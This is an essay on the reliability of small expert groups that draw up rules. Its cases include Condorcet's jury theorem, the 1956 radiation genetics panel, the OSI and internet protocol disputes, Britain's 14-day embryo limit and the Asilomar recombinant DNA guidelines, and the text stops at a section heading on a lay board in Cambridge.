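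Committees often vote instead of averaging numbers. The classic argument for large committees is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If each voter is more likely than not to choose the better of two options, and the voters' chances of being right are independent, the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows. Eleven independent voters who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority about 92% of the time, but if all eleven always vote the same way, the majority is right only 70% of the time.

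The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they share evidence, concepts or methods. Secret ballots don't make voters independent, because they leave these shared sources of error in place.

In *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, Dietrich and List (2004) proved that as a jury grows, its chance of reaching the right verdict approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading, and goes no higher. In their example, the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene. Adding jurors doesn't fix this, because they would all see the same hair. Suppose the evidence points the right way 90% of the time, and each of eleven jurors has a 70% chance of reading it correctly. The majority will be right about 84% of the time, and adding more jurors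 cannot raise that above 90%.

On questions where common training leads most people astray, the majority of a larger group is more likely to be wrong than that of a smaller one. If each adviser has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of eleven has a chance of about 25%. An official could not tell from the vote that this was such a question, because the result would look like a solid majority of qualified people. Similarly, Cooke found that the experts who agreed most with their colleagues about the plausible range tended to be more accurate than the others when the panel was accurate on the whole, and less accurate when it was not. Agreement alone did not predict how well a panel would do.

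However, the effective number can make voting look worse than it is. *The Phases of Hierarchy* gives the example of voters who all copy a single opinion some of the time and otherwise judge independently. If they copy half the time, and each is right 70% of the time either way, the formula gives 1.8 independent opinions for eleven voters. Yet their majority is right about 81% of the time, slightly more often than that of three independent voters. With very many voters, the majority's accuracy approaches 85%. The formula is therefore only a rough guide to votes, although it is exact for the precision of an average.

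Shared assumptions do the most damage when they lead everyone to the same wrong answer, because varied mistakes are easier to outvote. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on pooling answers from many small language models, points out that the right answer to an open-ended question can win with a minority of the votes if the wrong votes are spread over many different answers.

### When everyone hears the same bad result

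Honest researchers can also become more alike by reading each other's results. In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman borrowed a model from economics to study this. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) describes a version in which scientists repeatedly choose between two options. One succeeds half the time and the other slightly more often, but nobody knows which is which. Each scientist tries whichever looks better so far, shares the results with the colleagues she is connected to, and revises her opinion using their results as well as her own.

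Suppose doctors are choosing between two treatments, and the better one works 51% of the time. A doctor who tries it on ten patients will see fewer than five recoveries about 35% of the time, just by bad luck. If every doctor hears about a few early failures, they may all switch to the other treatment, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If only a few doctors hear, others carry on with the better treatment and eventually have enough results to persuade everyone.

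Zollman's simulations showed that a community could be more reliable when its members knew less about each other's results, though it also took longer to agree. Taken at face value, this is an argument against small fields in which everyone reads everyone else's drafts.

But when Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner (2016) reran the models with other settings in *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?*, the benefit of fewer connections often disappeared. They called cutting connections "a robustly poor recommendation" for real communities. *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020) summarises them as finding that the effect arises only when the better option is difficult to tell from the worse one. In a survey of such models, Zollman (2025) concluded that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

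Young fields have few researchers and little data, so hard problems are common and the effect is more plausible there than in an established science. Free-riding may be a second cause. *The Impact of Connectivity on the Production and Diffusion of Knowledge* (2022) models people who can learn from each other's experiments and so leave the experimenting to others. A better-connected community spreads what it knows faster but may discover less.

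Evidence from real research is harder to find. *Centralized "big science" communities more likely generate non-replicable results* (2018) linked papers that tested the same claim by how many collaborators, methods and references they shared. Claims from dense, centralised groups were less likely to replicate than claims from many separate laboratories. The claims were not randomly assigned to groups, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of question each type of group studies. Still, the result is a reason not to count ten papers as ten confirmations when the same people wrote most of them.

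### The 1956 radiation panel

In the mid-1950s, while nuclear tests were spreading fallout around the world, the US National Academy of Sciences asked a panel of geneticists how radiation would affect future generations. One member, Hermann Muller, had won a Nobel Prize for showing that X-rays cause mutations in fruit flies. The panel reported in 1956 that genetic damage rises in proportion to the dose and that no dose is entirely safe. Regulators later applied the same idea to cancer. This idea, now called the linear no-threshold model, underlies radiation limits in much of the world.

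The panel's chairman, Warren Weaver, had asked the geneticists to estimate separately how much harm a given dose would do to the American population. Edward Calabrese, a toxicologist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reconstructed what followed from the members' letters and papers. By his account, nine of the twelve geneticists sent estimates and three declined. The estimates differed so widely that some members feared the public would lose confidence in the panel's advice, and the published report mentioned only six. Calabrese calls this deliberate misrepresentation.

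If he is right, the panel did the difficult part by collecting separate estimates, which show whether a group's members really agree, but then wasted the benefit. The geneticists agreed on the shape of the relationship, which they had learned largely from the same fruit-fly research, but not on how much damage to expect. Readers would have treated the published figures with more caution if they had known that three of the twelve would not guess.

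The physicist Jan Beyea replied in 2016 that the report was neither biased nor corrupt. Beyea also argued that later Academy panels had formed their own view from data on mice and humans, and that the United States would probably have adopted the linear model in the 1950s even without the geneticists. These last two arguments are a good answer to the claim that hidden disagreement in 1956 explains today's rules, but they are weaker against the charge that the panel hid the disagreement, which could be true even if hiding it had no effect.

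Whether the rule is wrong is still disputed, because any harm from very low doses is too small to distinguish reliably from the ordinary rate of cancer. An Academy review endorsed the linear model in 2006, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission rejected petitions to abandon it in 2021. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the commission to reconsider its reliance on the model. A change of policy would not show that the geneticists were wrong, since the order was also meant to speed up reactor construction.

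Blind spots shared by honest experts may not be the only explanation for the case. Calabrese has also cited letters suggesting that some panel members hoped alarm about radiation would bring money for genetics research. If so, self-interest and common training pushed the panel in the same direction, and we can't tell from the published report which mattered more.

### Remedies for a group that agrees too easily

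Janis recommended that groups appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, but everyone knows the advocate is acting. In experiments that Charlan Nemeth and colleagues published in 2001, people who faced someone with a sincere minority opinion came up with more original ideas than people who faced an appointed advocate. Stefan Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reported in 2006 on 135 groups of three that had to choose the best of four job candidates, with the decisive information split among the members. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong favourite hardly ever found the best candidate. Groups that began with real disagreement found that candidate significantly more often, even when no member had started with the right answer.

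These results suggest that choosing members who already disagree works better than assigning someone to object. However, they come from short exercises, and a dissenter on a real panel may have to work with the same colleagues for decades.

Some experiments also support changes to procedure. Esser describes an experiment in which groups that had to answer for their decisions found it harder to agree, shared influence more evenly and took fewer risks. A follow-up found similar benefits for groups of men but not for groups of women. In another experiment, groups that had to decide unanimously made worse choices than groups that needed only a majority.

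Anonymous estimates deal with a different problem, which is that people move towards each other's answers. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) cites a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and colleagues as evidence that estimates become more alike when people can see each other's answers, and that the group's accuracy can suffer. The Delphi method is meant to keep the useful part of discussion without the pressure. Experts give estimates anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own over several rounds. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two. Compared with a simple average of separate estimates, they won in twelve, lost in two and tied in two. These counts do not measure how large the gains were.

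Anonymity can stop advisers from becoming more alike, but it can't undo what they learned from the same textbooks. If it lowered the correlation among twelve advisers from 0.5 to 0.39, they would count as 2.3 independent opinions instead of 1.8. Including a few people from a separate line of research would probably help more than anonymity.

How an official combines the answers may matter more than either remedy. Averaging experts' best guesses works badly when one guess is wrong by a factor of a million, because it dominates the average. In 49 panels that Cooke discusses, the average of the guesses missed by about 1,472 times the true value. Combining the experts' full ranges of uncertainty, with equal weight for each expert, cut the typical miss to 3.8 times the true value. Giving more weight to experts who had done well on test questions cut it to 2.2. Cooke has spent much of his career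 developing this kind of weighting, but the drop from 1,472 to 3.8 does not depend on it.

He advises looking for better experts instead of bigger crowds. To identify them, an official needs test questions from the same field whose answers are known or soon will be. Such questions may not exist for the rare and severe harms that most worry the people who write a new technology's first rules.

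## The view that a small expert group is the best a new field can have

Someone has to write a new field's first rules before anyone can check which experts are reliable. Defenders of small expert groups argue that the alternatives are usually worse.

### How governments learn from experts

The political scientist Peter Haas gave the best-known account of how such groups gain influence. His *Introduction* to a special issue of *International Organization* (1992) defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence and a common policy aim.

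Haas thought that governments facing technical problems often don't know what they want or how to pursue it, though many theories of international relations assume they do. When officials first heard that the ozone layer was at risk, they didn't know how the chemistry worked, how the problem connected to others or which policy would serve their country. Officials in that position often need a crisis before they ask for help. Experts then explain how the process works and the likely results of each course of action. Officials who accept the explanation may change their goals as well as their methods. Experts who take jobs in ministries and international secretariats can keep their view in place after the crisis passes.

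The theory explains why experts have influence, but influential experts can still be wrong. Shared beliefs about causes help a network give clear advice, but they also make its members likely to err in the same way. Haas himself warned in a footnote that people who believe they are serving the common good can do serious unintended harm, and he cited research on the faith in offensive warfare before the First World War. He also thought that politics usually settles the matter when the evidence is ambiguous and the experts split into camps.

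David Toke, as Dunlop reports in *Epistemic Communities*, complained that Haas gave experts too much credit for shaping officials' views, and interest groups and social movements too little. Dunlop noted two decades after Haas's theory appeared that few studies explicitly test it, so the evidence can't settle the dispute. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, found that most of the research looked narrowly at groups of scientists, one case at a time. Such studies can show that experts influenced a decision, but not how often their advice was good.

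### The case for keeping the group small

The simplest argument for a small group is that nobody else knows enough. People who have never built or run a system can't easily tell whether a rule is workable. But experts who know how a technology works may not know whom it will affect or how much risk those people should bear. Haas himself observed that even technical decisions settle who gets what and who loses by it. Experts can explain the facts to a wider group and let it decide.

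Defenders also point out that delay does harm. A dozen people who know each other can finish a draft in months, while a broad consultation may take years, during which the technology spreads without rules. But people who want to write the rules without outside interference have a reason to exaggerate the urgency, and may honestly overestimate it. A temporary measure can sometimes allow enough time to consult more widely.

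A small group can also agree on a clear limit, such as a number an inspector can check, where a large group might settle for vague wording that everyone can accept. But a clear limit can still be wrong, and people may grow so used to it that it becomes hard to change.

The last argument for a small group is that an open process gives its seats to organised interests, because ordinary people rarely take part. Those interests may win or block each other. The organisers of Asilomar similarly defended their narrow agenda as the way to reach agreement in the time they had. But an industry that wants to capture a small group has fewer people to win over, and a large group may stall because of its voting rules rather than its size.

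### OSI against the internet protocols

In computer networking, a broad group and a small one can be compared almost directly, because both worked on the same problem at the same time. In 1977 British representatives asked the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to write standards that would let any company's computers exchange data with any other's. The project was called Open Systems Interconnection, and the historian Andrew Russell describes what became of it in *OSI* (IEEE Spectrum, 2013). Dozens of delegates from ten countries attended its first full meeting in 1978, and all of them had commercial interests to protect.

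The telephone monopolies wanted a connection set up before each exchange of data, as in a phone call. Many computer engineers wanted to cut messages into packets and send each packet separately. The delegates couldn't agree, so they put both designs into the OSI standard, which made it larger and more complicated. IBM, which sold its own networking system, was skilled at exploiting such quarrels. Governments backed OSI anyway, and the US Department of Commerce required it in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. The effort had collapsed by the mid-1990s.

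The winning protocols, TCP/IP, came from a much smaller group. Vint Cerf had chaired an international group that spent years agreeing on a proposal, but the telephone industry's standards body rejected it as risky and untested. He resigned as chair in late 1975 and joined Robert Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where the two directed a small community of contractors. Russell has argued that these engineers could move faster because they had only one customer to satisfy.

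Dave Crocker, who took part in the internet work, thinks Russell confuses central funding with central control. In *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), he recalls that the engineers were independent people who had to persuade one another. He thinks the two sides differed in how they reached agreement. OSI delegates sought unanimity and got it by including everything on everyone's wish list. The internet engineers needed only "rough consensus", so they kept the features that nearly everyone wanted and left the rest for later.

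Suppose ten delegations each have a 95% chance of independently accepting a proposal. The chance that all ten accept is about 60%, but the chance that at least eight do is about 99%. With thirty delegations, the chance of unanimity falls to 21%, while the chance that at least 80% agree rises above 99.9%. Real delegates don't decide independently, but a broad group that can overrule a few holdouts need not stall.

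John Day, who worked on both sets of protocols, defends the formal process in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026). He writes that ISO's several rounds of review were slow on purpose, to give every interested party in each country a chance to catch mistakes. He also says that he used formal votes to get around IBM when it was blocking work. If so, the procedures that slowed OSI also gave its members some protection against a powerful company. Day blames OSI's failure on the decision to work with the telephone monopolies, whose aims were incompatible with those of the computer engineers.

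The contest between TCP/IP and OSI wasn't a fair test of group size. The US government paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and on 1 January 1983 ARPA stopped supporting the older protocol, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connection. Companies could use TCP/IP free, but had to buy the OSI standards from ISO on paper. Small groups without such backing did worse. Louis Pouzin, whose packet design Cerf and Kahn had drawn on, led a French project called Cyclades. He publicly criticised the French telephone authority, and between 1975 and 1978 his project lost its government funding.

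### The revolt after Kobe

By 1991 the internet was running short of its 32-bit addresses, and the lists machines used to direct traffic were growing too long. A study group proposed a more efficient way to hand out addresses, called CIDR, but reached no firm conclusion about the long term. The Internet Engineering Task Force's steering group wanted six more months of analysis.

The Internet Architecture Board, a small body that then had the final say on internet standards, met in Kobe, Japan, on 18 and 19 June 1992. It proposed to base the next version of the internet protocol on CLNP, an OSI protocol that did much the same job with longer addresses. The board's chair announced the plan on 1 July. Chapin (1992), in *IAB's proposals in response to the work of the ROAD group*, argued that the engineers did not have time to let rival proposals compete until one proved itself, as they usually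 did, because the internet might "drown in its own explosive success" first.

The next day a network engineer called the plan a disaster. In *IPv7 (CLNP) a mistake*, Partridge (1992) warned that the engineers would need ISO's approval for every later change. CLNP also did not support multicast (sending one stream of data to many recipients), which some internet products already offered. Since CIDR would give the engineers some time, he asked why they shouldn't develop at least one alternative in parallel.

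The two sides agreed on much of this. In *IP Version 7* (1992), the draft behind the announcement, the Internet Architecture Board had insisted that the internet's own bodies keep control over changes and that multicast keep working. The two sides disagreed about whether CLNP could meet those conditions. Partridge was not an outsider in the ordinary sense, since he and Chapin both wrote from addresses at the same company, BBN. Members of a field can disagree openly despite close ties if they are free to do so.

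The argument peaked at the task force's July meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, Clark (1992), a leading member of the community since 1976, gave the engineers a motto, saying that they rejected "kings, presidents and voting" and believed in "rough consensus and running code". On the next slide, which is quoted less often, he listed "setting long-term direction" among the things the engineers were bad at.

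IEEE Spectrum overstates what happened when it reports that the engineers sacked their leaders. Steve Crocker, who chaired the group that reviewed the decision process, records in *The Process for Organization of Internet Standards Working Group (POISED)* (1994) that the board's own members proposed handing the final decision on standards to the steering group. A committee of seven volunteers, drawn by lot if more came forward, would choose the members of both bodies. Crocker also reports that many or all of the board's members thought they had been giving advice in June, while many engineers took it as a decision.

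The participants still disagree about who was at fault. In a 2013 exchange with Dave Crocker, the engineer Tony Li called the board an "old boy's network" that had made a misstep, but thought the community had overreacted. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, replied that the board had cut off a consensus effort that was making progress. In a 1992 *Network World* interview excerpted by Elon University, Chapin himself had said that the internet's management used to be "sort of an insiders' club".

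Nobody knows whether CLNP would have been a mistake, because the engineers never adopted it as the internet's next protocol. Crocker thought it was holding up well on technical merit before Kobe, and the revolt may have defeated a good proposal for bad reasons. Brim (2002) recalls in *One man's view of Internet history* that the study group had leaned weakly towards CLNP, and that the later choice depended mostly on how well people promoted the rival designs.

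The board's reasons turned out to be weak, though. Bob Braden, in the same exchange with Brim, wrote that the decision rested on a belief that OSI was inevitable, but OSI had failed within a few years. The board also overestimated the danger of waiting. The engineers defined a different successor, IPv6, in 1996, and by 2013 it carried only about 1% of the world's internet traffic. The old protocol had carried nearly all of the internet's growth for two decades, so another six months of analysis would probably have done little harm.

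### Small, or easy to refuse?

The internet's designers may have succeeded less because they were few than because other people could ignore them. *Making Standards the IETF Way* (Crocker, 1993) argues that a standard's developers have little leverage over its adopters, even when a government has endorsed the standard. *Running Code* (APNIC Labs, 2021), for example, describes how equipment makers helped public agencies write excuses for not following their own governments' OSI policies. OSI came from a broad committee, and users rejected it just as the engineers rejected a small board's plan.

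Being small probably helped at the start, when Cerf and Kahn needed a working design more than agreement. By 1992 it mattered much less. Attendance at the task force's meetings grew from 40 in 1987 to about 700 in 1993, and anyone could join a working group by email. This large, open group kept producing standards, although Crocker complains that most internet work now takes years, as OSI's did.

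The engineers also tested their ideas before committing to them. A specification could not pass the middle stage of approval until at least two teams had built versions that worked together. The task force dropped that formal stage in 2011. By August 2021, according to APNIC Labs, only 122 of its 4,832 standards-track documents had reached the final stage, apparently because most people were content to stop at the first stage.

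A company that dislikes a law can't use a different one. The internet's history therefore supports letting a small group write proposals that others can test and reject, but it offers much less support for letting such a group write binding rules. ARPA's contractors had no real choice in 1983, but even they were only told which protocol to use on a network that ARPA paid for.

### The 14-day limit on embryo research

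Britain's limit on embryo research is a better test because it became law. The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation was born in England in 1978, and the technique also let scientists study living human embryos in the laboratory. In 1982 the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair a committee on what the law should allow. Its sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers and a theologian. Anne McLaren, a developmental biologist, explained to the others how embryos grow.

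The committee recommended in 1984 that nobody should keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. An embryo can also no longer split into identical twins after roughly this time, so some people see it as the start of a single individual.

Warnock's committee did not claim that biology had settled the matter. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists had suggested 17 days, when the nervous system begins to develop, and other bodies preferred different stages. The committee concluded that "some precise decision must be taken, in order to allay public anxiety". It chose to count days because embryos develop at different speeds, and a date is easier to check than a stage of growth.

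Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos, and the committee published their dissent. By Calabrese's account, the radiation panel of 1956 had hidden its disagreements to protect public confidence. Despite the published dissent, the Warnock committee's main recommendation became law after six years of open argument. In 1985 a bill to ban embryo research won a large majority in an early House of Commons vote but ran out of time. Medical bodies operated a voluntary licensing scheme until Parliament put the 14-day limit into the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

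The 14-day limit on growing human embryos in the laboratory has lasted partly because for decades it barely restricted researchers. Nobody could keep an embryo alive for close to two weeks until 2016, when teams in Cambridge and New York reached 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the rule. Researchers had little reason to object to the limit before then, so its survival is weak evidence that 14 days was the right number.

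Once scientists could grow human embryos up to the 14-day limit, they began asking to extend it. The International Society for Stem Cell Research took growing them for longer off its list of prohibited work in 2021. In November 2024 Britain's fertility regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, backed an extension to 28 days, which would let scientists study a stage of development they can otherwise seldom observe. The authority can't change the limit itself, because it is in an Act of Parliament. Opponents fear that the limit will not reassure anyone if it is extended as soon as it restricts research. Supporters can reply that the Warnock committee chose 14 days by judgement, and that Parliament can use its judgement again.

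The case supports the claim that a small group can draw a clear line, but not that only specialists can do so. Most of Warnock's committee had no training in embryology. McLaren supplied much of the knowledge they lacked, which may have given her unusual influence over which stages of growth they thought important. The others still had to decide what those stages meant, and Parliament could have rejected their answer.

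### The defence in AI policy

Luke Muehlhauser, who led AI policy grantmaking at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), similarly argues that most concrete progress on the worst risks from AI came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples include the network of government AI safety institutes, the draft code of practice under the European Union's AI Act, companies' responsible scaling policies and export controls on advanced chips.

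Muehlhauser wants people who believe that superintelligence would kill everyone to say so loudly and often, and he calls a lack of political will the greatest barrier to reducing the risk. But he thinks public argument has limited effect while the evidence is unclear and AI failures have killed few people. Someone also has to turn general worry into a rule that an official can adopt, which takes patience and technical knowledge.

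This is a plausible account of who did the work, but a weaker defence of small groups, because Muehlhauser counts the existence of these measures as progress, and a rule can exist without being any good. He also lists successes but leaves out little-known projects that failed or did harm. Geddes found the same problem in studies of fast-growing economies. Muehlhauser funds such work, including fellowships that place people in policy jobs, so he has an obvious reason to think well of it, though he also knows it better than most of his critics do.

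His examples also involved different numbers of people. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the European code, but more than a thousand people and organisations had a chance to comment. Companies wrote their own scaling policies and can rewrite them when they choose, but chip makers must obey export controls whether or not they agree with them. An engineer who spotted a mistake in the controls could not stop them as the internet's engineers stopped the Kobe plan, and would have to persuade a government to change them.

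## Would the people left out have caught the errors? Recombinant DNA, 1973 to 1986

American biologists in the 1970s could not ignore the National Institutes of Health (NIH) rules on recombinant DNA as easily as a company could ignore an internet standard. David Baltimore, a biologist who helped write the first rules, told Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, that the agency provided upward of 90% of the research money at the time. Once the NIH made the rules a condition of its grants, they worked almost like law.

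Most of the people who drafted the recombinant DNA rules did recombinant DNA research themselves. Critics have complained ever since about who was left out, but it is harder to say what those people would have changed.

### From the moratorium to the guidelines

The worry began in 1971, when Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer class that she planned to put genes from SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* is a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The class's instructor, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg put the experiment off.

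Joining DNA from two species was still slow, specialised work. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, found a much easier way to do it with plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria copy and sometimes pass to one another. Biologists who heard Boyer describe the work at a conference that June asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and the academy turned to Berg.

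In a July 1974 letter, Berg's group asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: making new plasmids that could spread antibiotic resistance or toxins, and joining DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or other viruses. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) repeats the journalist John Lear's story that Cohen asked to join the group and Berg turned him down because the members would all be cancer researchers. If Lear is right, a group with no plasmid specialist proposed a halt to plasmid experiments. Berg invited Cohen to sign the letter only after Cohen threatened to write his own. Even so, scientists seem to have observed the moratorium everywhere.

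The Asilomar conference ended the moratorium on 27 February 1975. The next day the NIH's new Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee met for the first time and adopted the conference's statement as interim rules. It spent more than a year turning them into guidelines. Forty-eight biologists protested that one draft was too weak, and the committee reworked it before the NIH published the final version in June 1976.

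The guidelines relied on two kinds of protection. Physical containment ranged from ordinary laboratory practice to sealed rooms, and biological containment meant using weakened bacteria that were supposed to die outside the laboratory. Experiments that seemed more dangerous needed more of both, and the NIH banned a few.

### Who came to Asilomar

Berg settled the invitation list himself. About 90 of the scientists were American and 60 came from twelve other countries. Merck, General Electric and the drug company Searle each had a researcher there, and sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

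Sources differ on whether ethicists attended the Asilomar conference. Briggle, in the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, counts four lawyers and nobody from ethics, social science, ecology, epidemiology or public-interest groups. Berg, however, recalled "ethicists and lawyers" who had a great effect on the meeting.

The list of participants that Fredrickson printed explains most of the difference. Two of the four lawyers held posts at the Hastings Institute, a centre for the study of ethics in medicine and biology. Daniel Singer, whose wife Maxine was one of the organisers, was its vice president, and Harold Green was a trustee. The other two were the law professors Alexander Capron and Roger Dworkin. Dworkin came because he wrote to Berg and asked to speak. Berg was probably thinking of these men, but none was a professional ethicist, so Briggle is right on that point.

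Briggle slightly overstates the case on epidemiology. Ephraim Anderson, who directed a British public health laboratory for gut bacteria, had dealt with real epidemics. But he was one of very few attendees with that experience, and none were ecologists. Philippe Kourilsky, a French biologist who also attended, later regretted the absence of "ecologists with a global point of view".

Science for the People, an activist group whose members included working molecular biologists, sent an open letter asking for public participation and a longer moratorium. Berg had invited Jonathan Beckwith, one of the letter's signers, but he didn't come. The participants received copies of the letter but never formally discussed it.

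### How the organisers got an agreement

The scientists spent most of three days on technical talks and arguments about whose experiments were dangerous. The lawyers spoke on the third evening. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), Capron told the audience that it was "not competent to judge the risk-benefit ratio of experiments". Dworkin described how an injured laboratory worker might sue, and mentioned that the secretary of labor might have authority over the scientists' laboratories.

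Dworkin's talk made the bigger impression. Berg thought the session changed the outcome, because scientists who had wanted to carry on as before now saw that they could not leave without recommending something. Capron told Michigan Public (2025) that the lawyers warned that less well-informed people would step in if the scientists didn't take the lead. So outsiders affected the result, but mainly by frightening the scientists into agreeing, and they left the technical judgements alone.

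The organising committee stayed up that night writing a statement. The organisers planned not to hold a vote because, one of them later explained, "we thought we would be voted down". On the final morning another organiser, Sydney Brenner, asked for a show of hands anyway on whether work should resume with safeguards, and a large majority agreed. Berg called for a vote on the whole statement as the lunch bell rang. Only four or five people opposed it, including Cohen, James Watson (who had helped discover the structure of DNA) and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

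That vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Cohen protested that he couldn't support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted in favour but later said he had not had time to consider all the issues. The organisers kept editing after the vote, and Robert Sinsheimer, a biologist who had wanted more caution, thought the published version differed in several significant ways from the one he had voted on. Cohen and Boyer have said that some people were afraid to speak their minds. That sounds like groupthink, though a noon deadline would also explain a hurried vote.

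According to Grace's notes, which quote the historian Sheldon Krimsky, the working group on plasmids wanted its long report published in full because it thought the organisers' summary did not do justice to the science. The organisers refused, partly because readers might mistake it for a minority report and conclude that the scientists disagreed. Accounts of the meeting sometimes claim instead that the organisers suppressed a minority report, and Grace's own main text comes close to this.

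The one real minority report did reach the participants. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at the NIH, was the only member of his panel who wanted to delay experiments with animal virus DNA until researchers had safer bacteria and viruses to carry it. A day later the panel issued a new, unanimous statement that was closer to his position.

### Laboratory hazards rated too high

The feared epidemics never happened. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health. If something has not happened in *N* independent trials, its chance of happening in one trial is below about 3/*N* with 95% confidence, or three in 100 million for 100 million experiments. We can infer little from this about the experiments that the guidelines forbade, and someone could have missed a minor infection, but for ordinary work the early rules were far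 stricter than necessary.

A strict rule can still be sensible when nobody knows the risk. Berg said the committee's members thought there was probably little or no danger, but that none could say the risk was zero. Whether they should have known better depends on what anyone could have told them in 1975.

Anderson had a good deal of relevant knowledge and tried to share it. He and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, presented evidence that K-12, the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used, was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria. He also asked the members of the plasmid panel to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that cause epidemics. They admitted that they probably had too little experience, and Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad".

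He passes the test for being more than lucky, because he named the particular fault in advance and had experiments to support him. But equally qualified people disagreed with him. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist at the University of Alabama, had sent hundreds of colleagues a sixteen-page memo arguing for tighter restrictions, so an official in 1975 would have had to choose between two experts on the same bacterium. Curtiss changed his mind in 1977, after working closely with K-12.

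The organisers had also invited Anderson and heard his evidence, but they gave the participants little time to think about it. A few more specialists in infectious disease might have made the panel take his evidence more seriously, and Krimsky proposed asking their professional associations for nominations. Adding these specialists seems more likely than any other change to the guest list to have produced a better rule.

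The error also lasted longer than it had to. In June 1977, specialists meeting at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that scientists were very unlikely to turn K-12 into a dangerous germ by accident. The NIH did not substantially relax its rules until the end of 1978. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the advisory committee, attributes the delay mostly to the lack of a clear procedure for revising the 1976 guidelines. In his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, he adds that an activist health secretary and members of Congress who wanted a new regulator may have slowed things further. The extra scrutiny from outside probably helped keep an unnecessary rule in place. Walters estimates the total delay to research at two or three years at most.

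The same experts also overestimated one of their main safeguards, a mistake in the other direction that hardly anyone noticed and that caused no harm. To stop the weakened bacteria from surviving in the wild, scientists removed genes for making essential nutrients. The geneticist George Church and colleagues later found that such strains could live on the remains of ordinary *E. coli*, which is common in sewers and intestines.

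### Weapons and human genes

The organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and human genetic engineering off the agenda. Berg told Grace that scientists had no control over germ warfare and little useful to say about it. Baltimore said they felt unqualified to answer moral questions for the rest of civilisation. That is a good reason for biologists not to settle such questions alone, and also a reason to invite other people.

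The plasmid group had already described weapons in its report as perhaps the greatest hazard and urged an international treaty against them, so no outsider was needed to point out the danger. Fewer people read that warning because the organisers refused to publish the full report. The subject also looked less urgent because a treaty banning biological weapons was about to come into force.

The Soviet Union had begun a secret weapons programme, and Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, writes that members of the friendly Soviet delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. Leaving weapons out of the discussion was therefore a serious omission. It is much less clear that discussing them would have changed anything, since a government ready to break a treaty was unlikely to obey a statement by biologists. After the conference, Baltimore wrote to the US arms control agency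 to ask whether the treaty covered recombinant DNA, which was probably more useful than adding weapons to the statement.

People had also warned about human genetic engineering well before Asilomar. Beckwith and his colleagues did so in 1969, when they became the first to isolate a single gene. The bioethicist Leon Kass discussed the subject with Berg in 1970 and later sent him an outline of their conversation. Asilomar produced no rule on it, but nobody could yet genetically engineer a human.

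In 1980 Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission. The NIH found that he had broken its guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects, and restricted his grants. Its advisory committee then wrote guidance on human gene transfer by 1985, five years before the first authorised trial. Postponing the subject thus did little visible harm, partly because a standing committee could take it up later.

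### The patent nobody mentioned

In November 1974, three months before the conference, Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method, which it was to share with Boyer's employer, the University of California. Berg was not one of the inventors, but *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that he knew about the application before the meeting. Cobb reports that Berg was horrified. Berg did not tell the participants because the news would have made the meeting look like a scheme to end the moratorium and profit from the patent, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025).

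Outsiders could not have objected to a financial interest they knew nothing about, so the second of the three questions doesn't help with this error. The organisers should have disclosed the patent application, because people deciding whether to resume an activity need to know who expects to earn money from it. The patents eventually earned the two universities about $255 million.

Whether the patent affected the rules is a separate matter. Ending the moratorium suited the patent's owners, but strict containment did not, and Cohen voted against the statement. Most of the scientists there wanted to get back to their experiments, which was a stronger and more obvious motive than royalties. Stanford later claimed that the patent would help it enforce safety. Yi finds little evidence that it did, and notes that a University of California team broke the guidelines in the race to clone the insulin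 gene.

### A lay board in Cambridge

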